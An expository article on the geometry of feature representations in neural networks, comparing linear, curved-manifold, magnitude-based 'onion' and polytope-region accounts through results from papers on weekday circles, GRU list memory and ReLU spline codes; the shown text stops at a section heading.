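A circle with points all the way around it meets neither condition. Its two coordinates depend on each other under any rotation, because when one is at its maximum the other must be zero. A straight line meets the circle in at most two points, so no appreciable fraction of it lies on a line.

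Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replaced the two conditions with scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around some line. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second. They ranked 1,000 clusters of GPT-2 SAE entries by a product of the two scores. Weekdays ranked 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th. When the scores were combined in another reasonable way, months fell to 105th. Most of the other high-ranking clusters had no clear interpretation, and Engels and colleagues say they don't know why they found so few that did. The results support the claim that some features are irreducibly multidimensional,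 but they are little help in estimating how common such features are.

Those scores describe only the distribution of activations, so Engels and colleagues also intervened on the activations themselves. They gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems and 125 of the 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. They then moved the activation to another day's point in the plane that their circular probe had found, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. If the model had relied on information outside the plane to identify the day, this edit should have failed. In early layers, it pushed the output towards the new answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation did.

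The intervention also worked with the plane from the SAE cluster, which no one had fitted to weekdays. At layer 8 of Mistral, this plane changed the average logit difference between the old and new answers to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the supervised plane (more negative is stronger). When the experimenters applied both planes at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave −2.32, while the supervised one had no effect. They also tried points that belong to no day, sweeping the angle in 100 steps and the radius from zero to twice the normal size. The results suggested that the angle determines which day Mistral outputs. However, the experimenters recorded only the most likely day at each point, so the sweep divides the plane into areas with one answer each, a result that a supporter of the region account could also cite.

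### Why distance along the curve should mean something

A circle in calendar order suggests that neighbouring points have similar meanings. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, turn this into a theorem. They treat a feature as a set of values $z$ with a distance $d$ between them. For dates, $d$ could be the number of days from one date to another, counted the shorter way round the year.

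They make two assumptions. One is that a continuous, one-to-one map $\phi$ takes each value to a vector of length 1. The shape in activation space then has the same topology as the set of values: a cycle gives a loop, a timeline gives an open curve, and $m$ separate values give $m$ separate points. The other is that, for nearby values, cosine similarity depends only on the distance and falls as the distance grows:

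$$\cos\big(\phi(z),\phi(z')\big) = g\big(d(z,z')^2\big), \qquad g'(0) < 0 .$$

The rest is short. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, and $g(0)=1$, so for a small step

$$\|\phi(z)-\phi(z')\|^2 = 2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2 .$$

Every small step along the curve is therefore $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times the corresponding step between values. Adding up the steps shows that length along the curve is proportional to distance in meaning, however the curve bends. The straight-line distance between two far-apart points may not be proportional to distance in meaning.

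Curving the set of values lets a linear read-out compute more functions of $z$. If the values lie on a straight line, a linear read-out can recover $z$ but not $z^2$, or whether a date falls in summer. If the network gives $z$, $z^2$ and $z^3$ each their own direction, the values trace a curve through several dimensions, and the next layer can compute any cubic function of $z$ with one matrix multiplication. Elhage and colleagues expected features to be directions because linear read-outs take little computation, but Modell and colleagues start from the same fact and conclude that features can be curves.

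Modell and colleagues tested the theory on colours and dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model and on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small. To estimate length along the curve, they linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route through the links. For dates, this length correlated at 0.97 with distance in the calendar. The support for colours was weaker. The years were in almost perfect order (a rank correlation above 0.99), but recent years were too far apart. When they replaced each year by $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, using the year GPT-2 was released, the correlation between distances rose to 0.99.

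The logarithmic scale makes sense because distinguishing 1998 from 1999 is presumably more useful to a model trained on web text up to about 2019 than distinguishing 1908 from 1909. But the researchers chose this scale after the obvious one had failed, and they checked it on the same hundred years. The "mine" and "yours" labels in Othello had the same weakness until an intervention supported them. A natural follow-up would be to test whether the scale shifts accordingly in a model with a later release date.

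### Where the curves may come from

One explanation needs no computation with dates at all. Word-embedding models such as word2vec learn only from how often words appear near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, build on an earlier result that the principal components of such embeddings are approximately the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

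$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} .$$

$P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$. $M_{ij}$ is positive if the two words occur together more often than expected by chance. For words on a continuum, Karkada and colleagues assume a symmetry in which $M_{ij}$ depends only on how far apart the words are on that continuum. For example, January and February have the same value as November and December.

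For the twelve months, the matrix then contains just seven different numbers, $C(0)$ to $C(6)$, for months zero to six places apart. Each row is the row above it shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of any such matrix are waves, $\cos(2\pi km/12)$ and $\sin(2\pi km/12)$ for month $m$. The wave that completes $k$ cycles a year has the eigenvalue

$$\lambda_k = \sum_{d=0}^{11} C\big(\min(d,\,12-d)\big)\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{12},$$

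and the embedding scales it by $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$. With $k=1$, the cosine and sine together put month $m$ at an angle of $30m$ degrees on a circle.

Suppose that $C$ starts at 1 and halves with each month of separation. Then $\lambda_1 \approx 1.98$, $\lambda_2 \approx 0.98$ and $\lambda_3 \approx 0.61$. Once the average is subtracted, the first two principal components trace the circle once a year and account for 44% of the variance. The next two complete two cycles a year and account for 22%. A two-dimensional plot shows a clean circle, while a three-dimensional plot shows it rising and falling twice, like the rim of a saddle-shaped crisp. Modell and colleagues had noticed this kind of distortion when they added a third dimension to Engels and colleagues' plots.

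Real text comes close to the assumed symmetry. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) found that the average score for each separation accounted for 87% of the variation between month pairs in a 17-million-token sample of Wikipedia. The predicted positions matched the first four principal components with a mean cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled labels. The paper also extends the theory to other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, for example, transposition and inversion barely change the statistics of the 24 major and minor chords, and the theory correctly predicts two interleaved circles of chords.

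Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in both word embeddings and the language model Gemma 2 2B. In the embeddings of years, the curve departs from the predicted shape at the two world wars, where it has kinks because Wikipedia covers the wars so heavily that the symmetry breaks down.

In their most surprising experiment, they set every month–month entry, the statistic that seemed to matter most, to its chance value and built 1,000-dimensional embeddings for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", so each month's position can be recovered from its relations to such words. The months and ten seasonal words were enough to produce the circle, while number words did not help. In their mathematical model, the eigenvalues for the season grow in proportion to the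 number of seasonal words, whereas deleting the month pairs changes only 144 entries.

The proofs cover only word embeddings, but a language model also adapts to context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle in Gemma becomes rounder from layer to layer, and the theory doesn't explain how.

However, some of the linear account's best evidence is also consistent with the manifold account. If the leading components vary slowly along a concept, a linear probe can combine them to approximate the concept's coordinate well, and Karkada and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as the probe uses more components. A linear probe for latitude or year should therefore work even if the values lie on a curve, so its success doesn't favour either account.

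### Twelve features or one?

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, get the same circle from a starting point much closer to the linear account. They trained the autoencoder from *Toy Models of Superposition* on real text. Its input was a list of which of 10,000 words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia, and it had to rebuild that list from far fewer dimensions. Each word was a separate yes-or-no feature with its own direction. Overlap between directions was mostly noise to be filtered out in Elhage and colleagues' setting, but it can help in real text. For example, when "December" is present, its overlap with "Christmas" adds to the evidence for "Christmas", because the two words tend to appear together.

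With 1,000 dimensions, the Wikipedia model's directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. The circle depended on a shortage of dimensions and disappeared as their number grew. In a smaller experiment with twelve artificial features that were correlated in a cycle, the autoencoder arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and perpendicular to one another when it had twelve.

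A circle of months could be twelve linear features that the network has packed together according to their correlations. Prieto and colleagues call such features presence-coding. A value-coding feature is instead a quantity, such as an angle or a coordinate, that the network needs for a calculation. They trained a small network to say in which direction one US city lies from another, and showed it each pair of cities only once, so that no two cities were correlated in the data. The network still learned a map, from which a linear probe predicted the coordinates of cities outside its training set with an $R^2$ of 0.98 (1 would be perfect). Keeping only the map's dimensions lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%.

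They propose using this difference as a test. If an arrangement mirrors which features occur together, superposition may explain it. If it appears without any such correlations, the network has probably learned a value. The test is useful in a toy network, but it doesn't settle the case of weekdays or months in a language model, because the words are correlated and the model also has to do calendar arithmetic.

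The two explanations also predict different results when there are plenty of dimensions. Karkada and colleagues' embeddings reproduce the co-occurrence matrix, so the circle should remain at any embedding size if the original statistics are kept. Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder reproduces the words themselves, which it can do without a circle once every word can have its own dimension. A language model differs somewhat from both the embeddings and the autoencoder.

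### Looking for curves without choosing them by eye

Much of the early evidence began with someone recognising a shape in a plot. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, replaces this step with a regression. An ordinary linear probe has a fixed target, such as the release year of a film. Modell's Manifold Probe learns the target as well. Given activations $x_i$ with known values $z_i$, it looks for a function $f$ of the value that a linear read-out can predict, by minimising

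$$\sum_i \big(f(z_i) - w^\top x_i - b\big)^2 + \lambda_w\|w\|^2 + \lambda_f \int f''(z)^2\,dz .$$

The last term penalises wiggly functions, and a constraint keeps $f$ from being constant. The probe then fits a second function uncorrelated with the first, then a third, and so on. Finally, it regresses the activations on each $f_k$ to find a vector $u_k$. These vectors and functions give the curve $\hat\phi(z) = \sum_k u_k f_k(z)$.

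This method can return a straight line. If the network stored the year along one direction and nothing else in the text varied with the year, only the first function would be predictable on new data. Modell tried the method on Llama 2-7b with 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, using half of them as a test set. The first function was very close to the year, but several others were also predictable on the test set. After the five leading functions were rotated to make them easier to interpret, they roughly picked out different decades, with $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.44 on the test set. Adding points from the fitted curve to the model's activations also shifted the release years the model gave, so the curve affects its behaviour.

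The method assumes that the release date is independent of everything else in the activation, which weakens this evidence for a curve because works from different decades also differ in genre and style. If the model has a direction for disco, that direction will help to predict a function that peaks in the 1970s, and the fitted curve will bend towards it. We would also expect these decade functions if the model had a separate linear feature for each decade.

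Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, avoid this problem by generating the data themselves. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. The model must therefore have some internal estimate of the mean and spread, which Sarfati and colleagues call its belief state. They varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the spread fixed at 100, and the spread from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. In each case, the activations formed a smooth curve.

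Linear probes distinguished nine values of the mean with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. The probe for a mean of 350 was close to an interpolation between its neighbours, which would be odd if the nine values were unrelated categories. The paper also reports that a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 does worse the further along the curve it is applied, and takes this as a sign of curvature. But this test shows curvature only if the threshold is reset for each pair. Even if the means lay on a straight line, a probe with its threshold at 325 would fail to separate 600 from 650, because both are above the threshold.

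Moving in a straight line from the activations for 300 towards those for 700 gives clearer evidence. At the halfway point, the output had roughly the right mean but far too large a spread, whereas following the curve kept the spread close to 100.

This work also poses a problem for the additive mixture. If mean and spread were separate features, the activation for any combination of them should be the sum of a point on one curve and a point on the other, but Sarfati and colleagues could not reconstruct the full surface this way. Defenders can reply that mean and spread form a single two-dimensional feature, which the formula allows. But if they may merge features whenever addition fails, they can protect the additive mixture from almost any result, much as redefining features can protect the linear account.

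### What its supporters accept as evidence

Bhalla's and Sarfati's papers both come from Goodfire, an interpretability company and the account's most vocal supporter. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable". Its main example is a small model that predicts the next image of a car driving in a valley. The activations for different positions of the car form a curve. Moving along the curve moves the car smoothly in the predicted image, while moving in a straight line between points on it garbles the image or makes the car jump. Goodfire thus asks that the arrangement of activations match the structure of the concept, and that following it change the model's behaviour in the matching way.

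Supporters of the manifold account say less about what would count against it, although their tests imply some answers. Goodfire grants that ordinary steering vectors will work robustly wherever the geometry is linear, so if a straight path worked as well as the curved one, that would count against a curve for that concept. Modell and colleagues' tests would fail if similarity did not fall with distance, or if length along the curve were not proportional to distance in meaning. The plain scale for years failed in this way. But each of these results would refute only one proposed curve for one concept. The general account is as hard to refute as the weak linear hypothesis, and for the same reason.

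### Are seven points a curve?

The best-known example, the ring of seven weekdays, is also the easiest to attack, because the analyst adds the ring. Engels and colleagues concede that their plots show nothing "between" neighbouring days. Seven exact points also fail their strict definition of irreducibility. A line through two corners of a perfect heptagon contains exactly two of the seven points, so the points count as a mixture and look irreducible only on the softer scores.

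The order of the days around the ring shows that the network has learned how they are related, but it isn't evidence about the gaps between them. The order is unlikely to be an accident, because seven labels can go round a ring in 360 different orders, ignoring starting point and direction, and only one of these is the calendar's. But Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder also put twelve features in calendar order, and those features were separate.

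To examine the gaps between days, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the activations from layer 30 onto the plane of the seven days. The early phrases shifted towards the previous day and the late ones towards the next, so the model can produce intermediate points in the correct order.

This suggests an arc but doesn't establish one. The midpoint of a straight line between two neighbouring corners of a heptagon is only 10% closer to the centre than the arc, so a blend of Monday and Tuesday would look much the same in a noisy plot. Layer 30 is also close to the output, so a shift there might partly reflect which day the model is about to generate. And the result may not hold for other models. In Gupta and colleagues' plots of Llama-3.1-8B, the hour lay mostly outside the plane of the weekday ring, whereas in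 a continuous week the hours would fill in the arcs between days.

A better reply uses different examples. The 365 dates of the year fill in the gaps between the months, and in Modell and colleagues' text embeddings they follow a loop along which distance closely matches the time between dates. The mean of a list of numbers can take any value in a range, and Sarfati and colleagues could have sampled it as finely as they liked. The objection is much weaker against cases like these. It is probably right about weekdays, at least on present evidence, but the manifold account doesn't need weekdays to form a curve, because under Modell and colleagues' definition a feature with seven separate values should produce seven separate points.

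## The onion account: features told apart by magnitude

A curved feature still has its own subspace, so an experimenter can edit it without changing other features. On the onion account, several features share the same directions and differ only in magnitude. The main evidence comes from small recurrent networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues tested three accounts of the same networks in turn, each with an intervention that could fail.

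### A list in one vector

A recurrent network reads tokens one at a time and keeps a single vector, the hidden state, which it updates after each token. Csordás and colleagues trained such networks to repeat lists of one to nine random symbols from a set of 30, each list followed by a marker. The network cannot look back at earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the end of the list must contain the whole list. While repeating, the network receives each symbol it has just produced as its next input. Csordás and colleagues trained networks with hidden states of 48 to 1,024 numbers, five of each size, and networks of every size repeated at least 95% of new lists without a mistake.

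The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update the hidden state $h$ by

$$h_t = (1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t\odot u_t .$$

Here $u_t$ is new content computed from the current token and the old state, and $\odot$ multiplies channel by channel (a channel is one number in the state). The gate $z_t$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each channel. At 1 the new content replaces the old, and at 0 the channel stays as it was.

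### Three hypotheses

Csordás and colleagues tested the obvious linear hypothesis, that each position in the list has its own subspace. They trained a rotation of the hidden state and an assignment of each rotated dimension to one position or to none. They then replaced the base list's subspaces for about half the positions with those from a source list, and counted a success only if the network produced the whole mixed list. This worked almost perfectly with a hidden state of size 1,024 and hardly ever at size 128 or below.

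The experimenters next supposed that the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens. Pairs are useful for repeating a list, because a network that has just produced "b" and holds the pair "b, d" can produce "d" next. Pairs alone are not enough when "b" occurs twice. Every token except the first and last belongs to two pairs, so to change one of these tokens, they replaced both pairs. This hypothesis explained the networks of size 256 and about half the swaps at size 128, but not the networks of the two smallest sizes.

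The third hypothesis came from looking at the gates. At size 1,024, individual channels close abruptly at different points in the list and keep what they contain, which gives each position channels of its own. At size 64, all the gates close gradually and together, so the network adds each later token at a smaller magnitude than the one before.

Suppose that $u_t$ depends only on the current token. The weight of token $t$ in the final state is then its own gate value multiplied by $(1-z)$ for each later step. With gate values of 1, 1/11 and 1/111, three tokens have weights of about 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009. Up to a common factor, these are scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, which mark the tokens' positions.

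### Peeling and replacing a layer

Take the list Friday, Monday, Sunday, and give each day a vector of length 1, perpendicular to the others. The hidden state is

$$h = \text{Friday} + 0.1\,\text{Monday} + 0.01\,\text{Sunday}.$$

Friday has the largest magnitude, so the network outputs Friday. Friday then comes back as the next input, and the network subtracts it at scale 1. Monday is now the largest of what remains, and once the network subtracts Monday too, only Sunday is left. Each step removes one layer and exposes the next, which is why the account is named after an onion.

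To change the second day to Sunday, an experimenter removes Monday at scale 0.1 and adds Sunday at the same scale:

$$h' = h + 0.1\,(\text{Sunday} - \text{Monday}) = \text{Friday} + 0.11\,\text{Sunday}.$$

The network should now produce Friday, Sunday, Sunday. Both Sundays lie along one direction, and their number and positions are encoded only in the digits of 0.11. Changing the *third* day from Monday to Sunday would move the state in exactly the same direction as changing the second, but a tenth as far, so no subspace holds the second position alone.

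This state is still a weighted sum of directions, so it is a linear representation in Garg and colleagues' sense. In this tidy example, a linear probe could read off Sunday's coefficient, but not which day comes second, because that depends on a digit in the middle of the coefficient. Even if a defender of the linear account called the coefficient itself the feature, a sort of position-weighted count of Sundays, it would still fail Olah's test, because scaling it moves Sunday to other places in the list.

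The scales can also fall by a factor smaller than ten. If each is $\gamma$ times the last, the scales of all later tokens add up to at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of a given token's scale, and this fraction is below 1 whenever $\gamma$ is below one half. Csordás and colleagues built a toy model with $\gamma$ fixed at 0.4 and trained only the token vectors and the output layer. In all five runs, the model repeated every test list correctly, even though the ninth token's scale was less than a thousandth of the first's. Numerical precision must limit the length of such lists at some point. The real networks still worked with 16-bit numbers, perhaps because many channels hold redundant copies.

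### The intervention and its scores

For the trained GRUs, Csordás and colleagues learned a vector $E$ for each symbol and a scale $s_j$ for each position $j$, and replaced one symbol by another as in the example:

$$h' = h + s_j\odot\big(E[\text{new}]-E[\text{old}]\big), \qquad s_j = g\odot\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b .$$

Each channel has its own $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$, and the network stays frozen. The table shows the proportion of lists that were exactly correct, averaged over five networks.

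| Size of hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat task, no intervention | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear, single tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear, token pairs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The single-token test changes about half the list at once, while the other two change one symbol. The fair comparison at size 64 is therefore between pairs at 0.01 and the onion at 0.87, which is still a large gap. The onion intervention has 2,176 learned numbers at that size, compared with 2,016 free angles in the rotation alone, so its higher accuracy doesn't come from having more to adjust. It does need the fitted decay, as accuracy fell to 21% when $\gamma$ and $\beta$ were fixed at 1.

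### Did the search simply miss a linear code?

A score of 0.01 could mean that no such subspaces exist or that the search failed to find them. To tell these apart, Csordás and colleagues trained more networks that received only blank tokens while repeating, so they could not use their own outputs to peel off layers. At size 64 these networks solved the task perfectly, and the same search found token-pair subspaces that worked 95% of the time, while the onion intervention worked 41% of the time. The search can therefore find linear subspaces in 64 dimensions when they exist.

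Probe results support the same conclusion. On the original networks of size 64, a linear probe recovered the full list from the hidden state 1% of the time, and a small non-linear network did so 4% of the time. A newly trained GRU decoder recovered it 98% of the time when it received its own outputs as input and 25% when it did not. The hidden state therefore contains nearly all the information, but someone using only standard probes, linear or non-linear, would have concluded that most of it was missing.

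The control also complicates the usual explanation of why onions form. Csordás and colleagues attribute them to crowding. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, which is a lot to tell apart in 64 dimensions, while an onion needs only 30 directions. But the networks without feedback had the same 64 dimensions and stored the list linearly, so crowding can't be the whole reason. Feedback must also matter, because it makes the more compact code readable. Crowding looks more important at size 48, where the networks without feedback begin to fail.

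### When both tests succeed

At size 1,024 the three interventions score 1.00, 1.00 and 0.94. These scores don't show that the large networks contain an onion as well as linear subspaces, because the onion intervention also scores 0.98 on networks of that size without feedback, which by Csordás and colleagues' own argument cannot use an onion. They attribute this to the gates of a large network closing in order along the list, which an intervention with a separate decay curve for each of 1,024 channels can imitate closely enough. A high onion score is therefore very weak evidence of an onion at size 1,024, though it is informative at size 64, where the linear interventions fail.

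*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) raises the more general problem of what a causal test can show about linear and non-linear codes when the test assumes one of them. In one experiment, a non-linear alignment map scored almost perfectly throughout training, while a linear map's score followed the network's own performance more closely. The researchers were inclined to take this as support for linearity but could not justify the inference formally.

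The small networks do seem to use features that are not directions, and one such case is enough to refute the strong linear hypothesis as a claim about all neural networks. The finding may not extend to other tasks, because an onion suits a list that the network reads back in a fixed order, forwards or backwards, and is useless for looking up the fifth item directly. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes arise in other recurrent networks and in transformers, since language models also have far more features than dimensions, but they did not test this.

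### Magnitude in transformers

A transformer can look up earlier tokens through attention, so it has less reason to pack a list into one vector. It also normalises. Before each attention or MLP step, Llama-style models apply an operation called RMSNorm, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write (leaving out a learned rescaling) as

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|},$$

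where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Doubling $h$ changes nothing, so the step that follows cannot use a feature stored only in the overall length. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) makes the same point for models with normalisation in this position: the next step depends on an activation's direction far more than on its scale.

Onion representations are compatible with normalisation in transformers. Dividing Friday + 0.1 Monday + 0.01 Sunday by its length scales all three terms by the same factor, which preserves the ratios that mark position. Overall length also matters, because the model adds each step's output to the *unnormalised* activation, and the same addition changes a short vector's direction more than a long one's.

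A token's position in the text is a real example. Most transformers are given this information explicitly, but some do well without it, and *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) explains how they might. In an untrained transformer, attention at position $m$ roughly averages $m$ vectors. Averaging more random vectors gives a shorter result, and the variance across its coordinates falls as $1/m$. Normalisation need not erase this pattern, because the model adds the average to a token vector of constant size, so the ratio of their sizes still depends on $m$. In a trained model, the lowest layer kept the pattern and higher layers departed from it.

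In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) measured how well magnitude orders the tokens in small transformers trained on four tasks, one of which was to reverse a string of digits. On their score, 1 is perfect order and 0.5 is chance. Before training, magnitude scored at least 0.90 in every layer. After training, it scored between 0.43 and 0.85 in the last layer, while similarity of direction between nearby tokens still scored 0.76 to 0.85. Probes also predicted position better from direction than from magnitude. The magnitude code seems to be a by-product of the architecture and to be partly lost during training.

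For more abstract features, the best test so far had a negative result. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes given only an activation's length did little better than chance, while probes given only its direction did about as well as probes given the whole activation. This is good evidence that the models don't store these concepts in overall length. It isn't evidence for or against the onion account, because the direction of the combined vector would still preserve an onion's layers.

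Length does have other uses. When Aparin and Gaintseva steered strongly towards a concept, making the activation 20% longer reduced the damage to the model's fluency (perplexity on ordinary text fell by a factor of about 1.8) and barely changed the effect on the concept. The largest magnitudes in a transformer carry almost no information about the input. A few tokens have enormous values in a few channels, and Sun and colleagues show that normalisation turns these tokens' activations into nearly constant vectors, which the model uses to attract attention to the tokens regardless of their meaning. GPT-2 also has "confidence neurons", which lengthen the final activation so that normalisation shrinks the rest of it and the predictions become less certain. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni (2025) found these neurons inactive in versions of GPT-2 without normalisation.

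One later paper, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025), does report magnitude coding of concepts. The researchers recorded single neurons in Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-2 and two BERT models while the models read texts on different topics. In the neurons that responded most strongly, each topic had its own bell-shaped range of values, with limited overlap. Intervening only within one topic's range did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other topics than switching the neuron off. The narrower intervention is useful for editing, but the ranges are weak evidence for the onion account because the linear account predicts them too. If business and sport have different directions, their projections onto almost any single neuron will centre on different values.

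State-space models are a more natural place to look, because they are recurrent and have gates. In Mamba, the best known, a gate sets how strongly each token enters the state and how much of the old state fades. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave two Mamba-2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a person's name, followed by a long list in which to find that person's phone number. Rescaling the gates at the ten digits of the correct number could bring accuracy close to zero or close to perfect. Magnitude matters here, but it reflects how firmly the model stores a token rather than the token's position, and Olah's version of the linear account allows for differences in strength.

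*Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) cites a finding that a token's influence on Mamba's state decays exponentially with distance, which is closer to an onion. The newest token would then be in the outermost layer, which is the reverse of the GRU's order and the right order for repeating a list backwards. But an onion also requires the model to read the layers by peeling them, and neither Mamba paper tests for that.

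## The region account: polytopes, local experts and convex regions

In an onion code, a vector's length matters because the network uses it as a label. On the region account, length can matter simply because stretching an activation can switch some neurons on or off in many networks, which changes how later layers process it. The activation's meaning then depends on which region of activation space it lies in, and its direction only roughly indicates that region.

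In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed the region account as a correction to the linear account. The mathematics behind it is older and undisputed, but people disagree about whether it helps anyone understand a network.

### Two neurons, four regions

Take a layer that receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and has two ReLU neurons:

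$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-y).$$

The first neuron is on where $x+y$ is greater than 1, and the second is on where $x$ is greater than $y$. The lines $x+y=1$ and $x=y$ therefore cut the plane into four regions, and inside each one the layer does a single fixed calculation.

| Code | Region | Output $(a, b)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | $x+y>1$ and $x>y$ | $(x+y-1,\; x-y)$ |
| 10 | $x+y>1$ and $x\le y$ | $(x+y-1,\; 0)$ |
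| 01 | $x+y\le 1$ and $x>y$ | $(0,\; x-y)$ |
| 00 | $x+y\le 1$ and $x\le y$ | $(0,\; 0)$ |

Every output in the table is an affine map of $x$ and $y$. The regions are polytopes, meaning shapes with flat sides, and they may extend to infinity, as all four do here. Black and colleagues call the string in the first column a spline code. It has a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off.

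The same holds for larger networks. Let $D_c$ be the matrix with the code $c$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Two layers of weights with a ReLU between them then compute

$$W_2\,D_c\,(W_1x+b_1)+b_2 ,$$

which is a single affine map for as long as $c$ stays the same. In a deeper network the code lists the neurons of all the layers in question, so it names a region and also records the path that an activation takes through those layers. The boundaries of later layers bend where they cross those of earlier ones, and the number of polytopes can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

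The example also shows that an input's direction may not determine the output's direction. The input $(0.4, 0.2)$ has code 01 and gives the output $(0, 0.2)$. Doubling the input to $(0.8, 0.4)$ keeps its direction but switches on the first neuron, which changes the output to $(0.2, 0.4)$. Black and colleagues saw a similar effect in InceptionV1, an image classifier. When they scaled up a hidden activation for a picture of a cougar, the network classified the picture as a cheetah.

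A single polytope is usually too small to correspond to a concept. But two polytopes that share a boundary have codes that differ in one neuron, so the network normally applies similar affine maps to both. Black and colleagues therefore suggest that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes with similar maps. They add that this modifies the linear account without replacing it, because nearby polytopes usually contain similar directions.

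### Three predictions and their tests

If this is right, a direction with several unrelated meanings should pass through several regions that each have one meaning. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Black and colleagues clustered activations from InceptionV1 and from the MLP layers of GPT-2 small, then looked at the inputs in each cluster. Most clusters had a single recognisable theme, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA or an emotional state. Clustering the spline codes instead of the activations also worked, producing clusters for decimal points and for spans of time, even though a code records only which neurons are on.

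They count this as support, but the contrast with directions is weaker than predicted. When they searched GPT-2 small for directions using non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard method, most of the directions they found also had a single meaning. The individual neurons were confusing, but the linear account doesn't require neurons to be meaningful.

The clusters of activations are also weak evidence for regions in particular, because they show that similar inputs have similar activations, which every account predicts. A commenter on the paper described a more demanding test, which is to take one direction with several meanings and check whether the activations' positions along that direction alone fall into separate, meaningful groups. Black and colleagues clustered whole activations, which doesn't test this.

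They also predicted that a network should place more polytope boundaries between different classes of input than within one class. The number of boundaries between two activations is roughly the number of places where their codes differ. Dividing this by ordinary distance gives a density:

$$\rho(x,x') = \frac{\text{number of neurons that differ between } c(x) \text{ and } c(x')}{\|x-x'\|} .$$

In the trained InceptionV1, density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes. The difference was small but very unlikely to be due to chance, and it grew in layers closer to the output. An untrained network did not show this difference.

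This is the best of the three results, because training produced the pattern and the prediction could have failed. But part of the difference might come from how density is measured. If boundaries ran through the origin at random angles, the number of boundaries between two activations would be proportional to the angle between them, which grows slightly faster than straight-line distance. Two activations of equal length at 90 degrees would have a density about 6% higher than two at 60 degrees, without any learning. This effect might not show up in the untrained network, because Black and colleagues noticed that its activations for different images converged on the same output.

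Black and colleagues' remaining prediction was about how far an activation can be scaled before its direction loses its meaning. The linear account by itself doesn't specify this limit. They expected dense boundaries to mark it, so that the predicted class would change where an activation crossed many of them.

This was only half right. When they scaled an activation down, it crossed a dense shell of boundaries roughly halfway to the origin. When they scaled it up, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the predicted class still changed. They conclude that boundaries mark only the inner limit of a direction's valid range. Even that conclusion may be too strong, because although the shell was absent from an untrained network, it also appeared along random noise directions. Its presence therefore doesn't show that any particular meaning ends there.

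The failure on the outer side occurs because the predicted class can change within a polytope. The network applies one formula throughout a polytope, so the score for class $k$ there is a straight-line function $p_k t + q_k$ of the scale $t$. Two such lines with different slopes can cross, and the predicted class can change where they do, even with no polytope boundary nearby.

### Every such network has polytopes

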